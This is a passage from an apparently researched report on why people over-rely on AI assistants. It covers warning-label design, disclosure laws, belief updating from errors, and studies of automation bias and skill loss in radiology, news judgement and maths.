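California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also uses a three-hour interval, but only for users the operator knows are minors (Davis Polk, *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*). Unlike New York's law, it lets individuals sue (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, 2025).

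These messages serve a different purpose from a warning about errors. The New York governor's announcement, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, presents them partly as a way to interrupt long sessions. A user can know that a chatbot is a machine and still believe it when it gives a wrong drug dose. Some people may trust a machine more than a person with such facts. In the experiment on flattery by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, the label that only identified the chatbot as a machine made no detectable difference.

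The schedule also makes habituation likely. Someone who chats for half an hour every evening will never reach the three-hour reminder, but can see the opening message every day. New York's rule specifies what the message must convey and requires it to be clear and conspicuous, but doesn't require it to change. Operators could vary its wording and appearance, and the app-store experiment suggests that this would help people keep noticing it, though noticing it may not benefit them.

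### A constant notice or a rare one

A fixed warning under the chat box is easy to provide and covers every wrong answer, but because it appears with every answer, it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. It is also close to the worst design for holding attention. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists two conditions that speed up habituation, frequent stimuli and weak ones, and a line of small grey text that never goes away meets both conditions.

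A warning that appears only when an answer is probably wrong avoids this, but depends on how well the system can detect errors. The table gives an invented example with two detectors. The first flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, while the second, which is stricter, flags 50% and 1%.

| Errors per 100 answers | Notice | Warnings per 100 answers | Share of warnings on wrong answers | Wrong answers without a warning |
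|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Constant | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| 20 | First detector | 22 | 64% | 6 |
| 20 | Stricter detector | 11 | 93% | 10 |
| 2 | Constant | 100 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | First detector | 11 | 12.5% | 0.6 |
| 2 | Stricter detector | 2 | 51% | 1 |

When the assistant makes many errors, most of the first detector's warnings are right, so it is useful. If the assistant improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, seven out of eight warnings from the same detector are false alarms. Ancker and colleagues mention that people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it proves right. Users would then learn, with good reason, to dismiss this detector's warnings. A developer therefore has to make the detector stricter about when it warns as the assistant gets better, and accept that it will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

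Missed errors do more harm if users treat the absence of a warning as approval. The share of wrong answers that a user catches is:

share caught = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Here *s* is the share of wrong answers that the system flags, *h* is the share of flagged errors that the user catches, and *u* is the share of unflagged errors that the user catches. Suppose a user catches half of all errors without any warnings. The first detector then flags 70% of wrong answers (*s*). The user catches 90% of flagged errors (*h*), but checks the other answers less carefully and catches only 20% of unflagged errors (*u*). In total, the user now catches 69% of errors, up from half.

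If the user gets used to the flags and catches only half of the flagged errors, the total falls to 41%. That is worse than having no warnings, because the user has stopped heeding the flags but is still reassured when an answer has no flag. A user who had continued to catch half of the unflagged errors would be back at the original 50%. It may therefore be safer not to mark unflagged answers with a message such as "No issues detected", which some users could read as a guarantee.

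The tool that Elangovan and colleagues tested warned users often, flagging 44% of replies in the second week. Of the visible flags that participants rated, they found about a third unhelpful. A system could flag less often by warning only about serious problems, or only when users seem too trusting, as in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with pauses. But making warnings rare may not be enough to prevent habituation. Participants in the app-store experiment saw fewer than two dangerous requests a day and still habituated, perhaps because the same screen also appeared for harmless apps.

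Employers usually can't build an error detector, but they can tie a warning to the kind of task. A law firm could show one only when an answer contains a case citation, and have it tell staff to open and check the case before relying on it. Staff would see this warning less often than a general disclaimer. The firm could change the warning's wording and design from time to time, and should make it look different from the assistant's other messages.

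The same reasoning applies to email reminders. A monthly message that AI can make mistakes contains nothing new, and staff may soon delete it unread. A message describing a recent error from their own office, and how a colleague caught it, would at least differ each time. If staff had to look for the error before seeing the answer, the message would be closer to a short booster than a reminder, and the research on spacing would be a better guide to its timing.

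## What everyday use of an assistant teaches

Someone who gets one reminder a month may read hundreds of AI answers in that time, and people learn from those answers too. Accepting an answer usually works because most answers are right, and checking takes time and seldom reveals an error. An error that the user misses looks like one more right answer. Ordinary use can therefore undo the effect of a course on AI errors even if people remember all of it, although it can also reinforce the course where mistakes are easy to see.

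No known experiment has followed trained users through weeks of ordinary work to find out which of these happens. The available studies involved people without this training, and most lasted a single session.

### Ten errors in 200 answers

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an assistant 200 questions over two months. Ten of the answers are wrong, but she notices only two, so she thinks the error rate is 1% when it is really 5%. The two errors she caught were probably the most obvious, so she may also conclude that the assistant's mistakes are easy to spot.

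A good memory doesn't protect her. Suppose a course taught her to expect errors in 10% of answers, and she gives that lesson as much weight as 20 answers of her own. A standard rule for combining an earlier belief with new experience, which Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use as a benchmark, gives her new estimate:

expected error rate = (*S* × *e* + *n*) ÷ (*S* + *N*)

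Here *e* is the error rate the course taught, *S* is the weight she gives that rate, measured in answers, *N* is the number of answers she has seen since, and *n* is the number of errors she noticed. Her expected error rate is (20 × 0.10 + 2) ÷ 220, or 1.8%. If she had noticed all ten errors, it would be 5.5%. She remembers the course and reasons correctly from what she has seen, yet she expects only about a third of the errors that actually occur.

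She could have avoided this by checking all 200 answers, but at three minutes each that would have taken ten hours, and only ten of the checks would have found an error. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can often check a fact quickly, and suggests that checking may be a routine people follow whether or not they distrust the answer. If so, a course might do better to build that routine than to lower trust, because a long run of right answers can restore trust.

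Checking a random sample takes less work. Suppose the manager thoroughly checks 40 of the 200 answers and finds two errors. That gives an error rate of 5%, which matches the true rate. Her estimate would be too low if she divided the two errors by all 200 answers instead of the 40 she checked. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 17%, but it doesn't fall towards zero as she sees more answers without checking them.

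In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people tended to rely heavily on an assistant at first, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. People followed the one that was always wrong 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

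In the researchers' first experiment, even people who got feedback followed the always-wrong assistant much more than 21% of the time. Much of the gap is probably because that experiment ended with a question people felt unsure about, while two later ones ended with a question they had answered confidently. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes another experiment without feedback, in which participants as a group also learned nothing measurable about their AI adviser over time.

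### Growing readiness to accept advice

People may check an assistant's answers less after only a few good experiences with it. For *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in the United States and Britain to answer questions about short videos in three rounds. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos. Between the first and third rounds, the share of answers that people took from the assistant without watching the relevant part of the video rose by 15 percentage points for videos under a minute and by 17 points for longer ones.

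In the third round, this let people with a helpful assistant finish 15% faster than people without one when the videos were short, and 37% faster when they were long. But one group's assistant began giving plausible wrong answers in that round. When people in this group didn't watch the relevant part of the video, only about 20% of their answers were correct, roughly 30 percentage points lower than for people without an assistant who also didn't watch it. Their confidence stayed high, and people across the experiment rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5.

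A minority did become suspicious. When the videos were short, people got 15.7% of their answers from the misleading assistant and then checked them against the video, compared with 7.9% for the helpful one. For longer videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. Møller and colleagues attribute the errors partly to trust that built up in the first two rounds. That is plausible, but no group used the misleading assistant in the first round, so people might have accepted its answers just as readily without first using a helpful one.

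People also become more willing to act on personal advice, which rarely proves clearly right or wrong within a few days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations, one with their answers to a long questionnaire, or one with no information about them. After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would act on that day's advice.

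Willingness rose in all three groups. Among people using the chatbot that knew nothing about them, willingness rose by 0.08 points per session, or about 0.3 points from the first day to the last. Personalisation wasn't needed for this rise and at first lowered willingness, since the two personalised groups began 0.34 and 0.39 points below the group without it. The questionnaire group then partly caught up. The chatbot with a memory had no stored details about its users on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have been enough to put people off.

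The rise is small, and people who say they would follow advice may not do so. Each day also had its own topic, so some topics may have produced more practical advice. On the last day, Akbulut and colleagues tested overreliance by asking people to list possible uses for a paperclip, with help from a chatbot that offered some impossible ones. The groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. Nobody took this test at the start of the week, so it can't show whether five days of use had made people less critical.

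The only evidence over longer periods comes from surveys and correlations. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their dependence on AI three times over more than a year. Their average rating rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while their positive and negative feelings about AI both weakened. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who often used generative AI in daily life also relied more on its advice in an experiment. Frequent use may have increased their reliance, or people inclined to rely on AI may use it more often.

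### Wrong advice after a run of right advice

Professional experience reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

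| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well with correct suggestions, so a test with no wrong suggestions would not have shown the difference between them. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were right about twice as often as the others, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

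These percentages don't exactly measure overreliance, because a radiologist can reject the suggested category and still choose another wrong one. The experiment also can't show what effect the ten correct suggestions had, because Dratsch and colleagues showed them to every radiologist first, with no comparison group that saw errors from the start. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists read faster as the experiment went on. They might have been checking less carefully or just getting used to the software.

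There is some evidence from an eye-tracking study that wrong advice can change where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI failed to flag a cancer, radiologists looked at it less often and for less time. The median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%. A radiologist who never looks at a lesion cannot notice that the AI missed it, and so cannot learn from the mistake.

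### What people learn from errors they see

People rely on an AI less if they see its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

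The average bid was $0.27 among people who had seen one error, $0.24 among those who had seen three and $0.21 among those who had seen five. The difference between three and five errors was significant only on a one-sided test. Bids fell as errors increased, as expected, but only by 6 cents. They would have fallen by 20 cents, from $0.45 to $0.25, if people had taken the observed success rate as their own chance of winning and bid exactly what that chance was worth. Part of this weak response may be reasonable, since participants had to write their own prompts and might have done better or worse than the tool's record.

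People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid $0.23, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid $0.25, which is not a significant difference. For everyday use, the most important feature of the experiment is that people saw every error and then a summary of the error rate. Even under these ideal conditions, four additional errors in ten attempts lowered bids by less than 25%. Bids measure willingness to use a tool, so they don't show whether people would have become better at rejecting its wrong answers.

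Learning whether an AI was right doesn't always change how reliable people think it is. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people learned after each of 30 tasks whether the AI had been right, and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate didn't change. It was more likely to change when the result was surprising, so a noticed error should have more effect than another right answer from an AI that people already trust. The researchers caution that an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that people learned nothing, since they may have rounded their estimates or grown tired of giving them.

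Errors are easier to notice in some kinds of work than in others, since a faulty program may crash, while a report with a wrong sentence in it reads as normal. This may be one reason why experience seems to make users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, intervene more often. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%, according to Anthropic's analysis, reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

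The share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step also grows with experience, from about 20% among new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be right, but people who keep using a tool differ from those who give up on it, and the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors users missed.

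### Dependence after four weeks

People often have to solve a problem themselves to catch an error, and using an AI may weaken their ability to do so. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied this with 67 people over four weeks. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants first judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

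The chatbot improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. But on the new items at the end of each session, people were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they took more fake items for real. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but both measurements came right after participants had used the chatbot.

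Accuracy at the start of sessions, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so a larger loss is possible. Still, much of the problem seems to have arisen within sessions, with people partly recovering before the next one. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness after the conversations could explain this.

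The study had no control group that judged news for four weeks without AI, so boredom or harder items in the last session could account for some of the decline. The researchers had also removed the six of 55 items that their system misjudged, so agreeing with the chatbot was nearly always right. People's expressions of agreement rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4. This may be well-calibrated reliance on this chatbot, but the same habit would be a poor one with a less accurate chatbot.

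The study measures dependence, meaning how well people manage once the AI is gone. It doesn't measure how long the effects of training against overreliance last, because the participants had received no such training and, in the unaided part, had no AI advice to accept or reject.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) did include control groups. In the first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then on three more without it. AI users solved 57% of the last three, compared with 73% in the control group. But the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve basic problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. When a second experiment screened everyone beforehand, the gap was smaller, with AI users solving 71% and the control group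 77%.

Most of the second gap came from people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't prove that asking for answers caused the loss. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about ten minutes of AI use and did not check whether the loss lasted.

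Longer exposure may affect professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors, describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI. The share that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before a period of routine AI use to 22.4% after it. The study had no control group. Sánchez concludes that research has not established how large or lasting such losses are. If they last, a trained user could remember to check an answer but no longer be able to tell whether it is right.

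### A lesson that goes out of date

People can also remember a lesson perfectly and still rely on an AI badly, because the AI has changed. Suppose a user learned on a course that half of an assistant's answers were wrong, which was true at the time. The user's current model is wrong in 5% of cases, but the user still treats its answers as if half were wrong.

An example with 200 yes-or-no questions shows the effect. The user's *d′* is 1.5, about the same as Ben's, the more discerning colleague in the earlier invented example, and accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one. When half the answers are wrong, the best threshold is neutral. When 5% are wrong, under the rule from Peh and colleagues, the user should reject an answer only if the impression it leaves is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one.

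| | Old model, lesson correct | New model, same lesson | New model, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Threshold (*c*) | 0 | 0 | −1.96 |
| Overreliance rate | 23% | 23% | 89% |
| Underreliance rate | 23% | 23% | 0.3% |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 155 | 155 | 190.5 |
| Correct if the user accepts everything | 100 | 190 | 190 |

With the old model, the lesson raised the user's correct decisions from 100 to 155. With the new one, the same behaviour leads to 35 fewer correct decisions than accepting everything would, because the user rejects 43 right answers to avoid about eight wrong ones. If a delayed test included only wrong answers, the training would appear to have lasted perfectly.

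In the last column, a user who adjusts well to the better model accepts 89% of its wrong answers, up from 23%, and makes far better decisions. If a follow-up test uses a newer model than the original test did, a rise in overreliance may therefore come from sensible adjustment rather than forgetting. Researchers can avoid confusing the two by keeping the assistant's error rate the same in both tests, telling participants what it is, and recording how they treat right answers as well as wrong ones.

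In practice, users can often check an answer instead of choosing between blind acceptance and rejection. At three minutes per check, they spend six minutes for each error they find when half the answers are wrong, and an hour when 5% are. Checking is worthwhile if the harm from an error exceeds the cost of finding one:

harm from an error > cost of a check ÷ error rate

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm an error would do. If a wrong delivery date takes ten minutes to correct, the date is worth checking with the old model but not with the new one, which makes fewer errors. A dose or contract sum is worth checking with both. A course that teaches this rule should stay useful longer than one that teaches a fixed error rate, though users still need a recent estimate of the rate, which they can get from random checks.

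A course can become outdated within a year. In early 2026, The Decoder cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Staff taught in January never to give an assistant a whole day's programming work would now be following outdated advice.

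Accuracy can also jump without a new model. Rani and colleagues tried out versions of their fact-checking chatbot on a small sample of news items. GPT-4o judged 43% of the items correctly without a web search and all of them correctly with one, although it later got six of the full set of 55 wrong. A user who had learned to distrust the version without search might not know that anything had changed.

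AI systems also improve unevenly. Anthis and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier", where they fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. A single overall error rate can therefore mislead users even when it is up to date. A purchasing manager would need separate estimates for summaries, calculations and legal questions.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As errors become rarer, people tend to miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it in searches for rare targets. In an experiment described in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled medical images missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one. When targets were more common, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. This pattern looks at least partly like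 the change of threshold in the last column of the table above, and people may not have looked less carefully when targets were rare.

Experience can also make rare errors seem less likely than they are. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) summarises research showing that people who learn from repeated choices tend to give rare events too little weight in their decisions, while people who decide from a written description do not. A course on AI errors provides a description, and daily use then adds experience. If the finding applies to AI users, they may gradually give errors too little weight even when they have noticed every one.

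The errors that remain may also be on harder questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped them where the AI was right but made no meaningful difference where it was wrong, which is where human correction was most needed. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

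Errors are also harder to spot in longer tasks, where one wrong step can be surrounded by many right ones. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who reviewed an AI agent's work missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not noticeably more accurate.

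Rarer errors are still usually an improvement. If an assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and a user misses half of the errors, ten go unnoticed. If it gets two wrong and the user misses 80% of them, 1.6 go unnoticed. But the total harm could grow if users respond by giving the assistant more important work, since each missed error would then do more harm.

An employer could plant known errors among the assistant's answers as a follow-up test, and this might also keep staff in practice because they would encounter errors more often. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as real ones, or staff would learn to spot only obvious ones. The employer would also have to tell staff afterwards which errors were planted, so that they don't blame the assistant for them.
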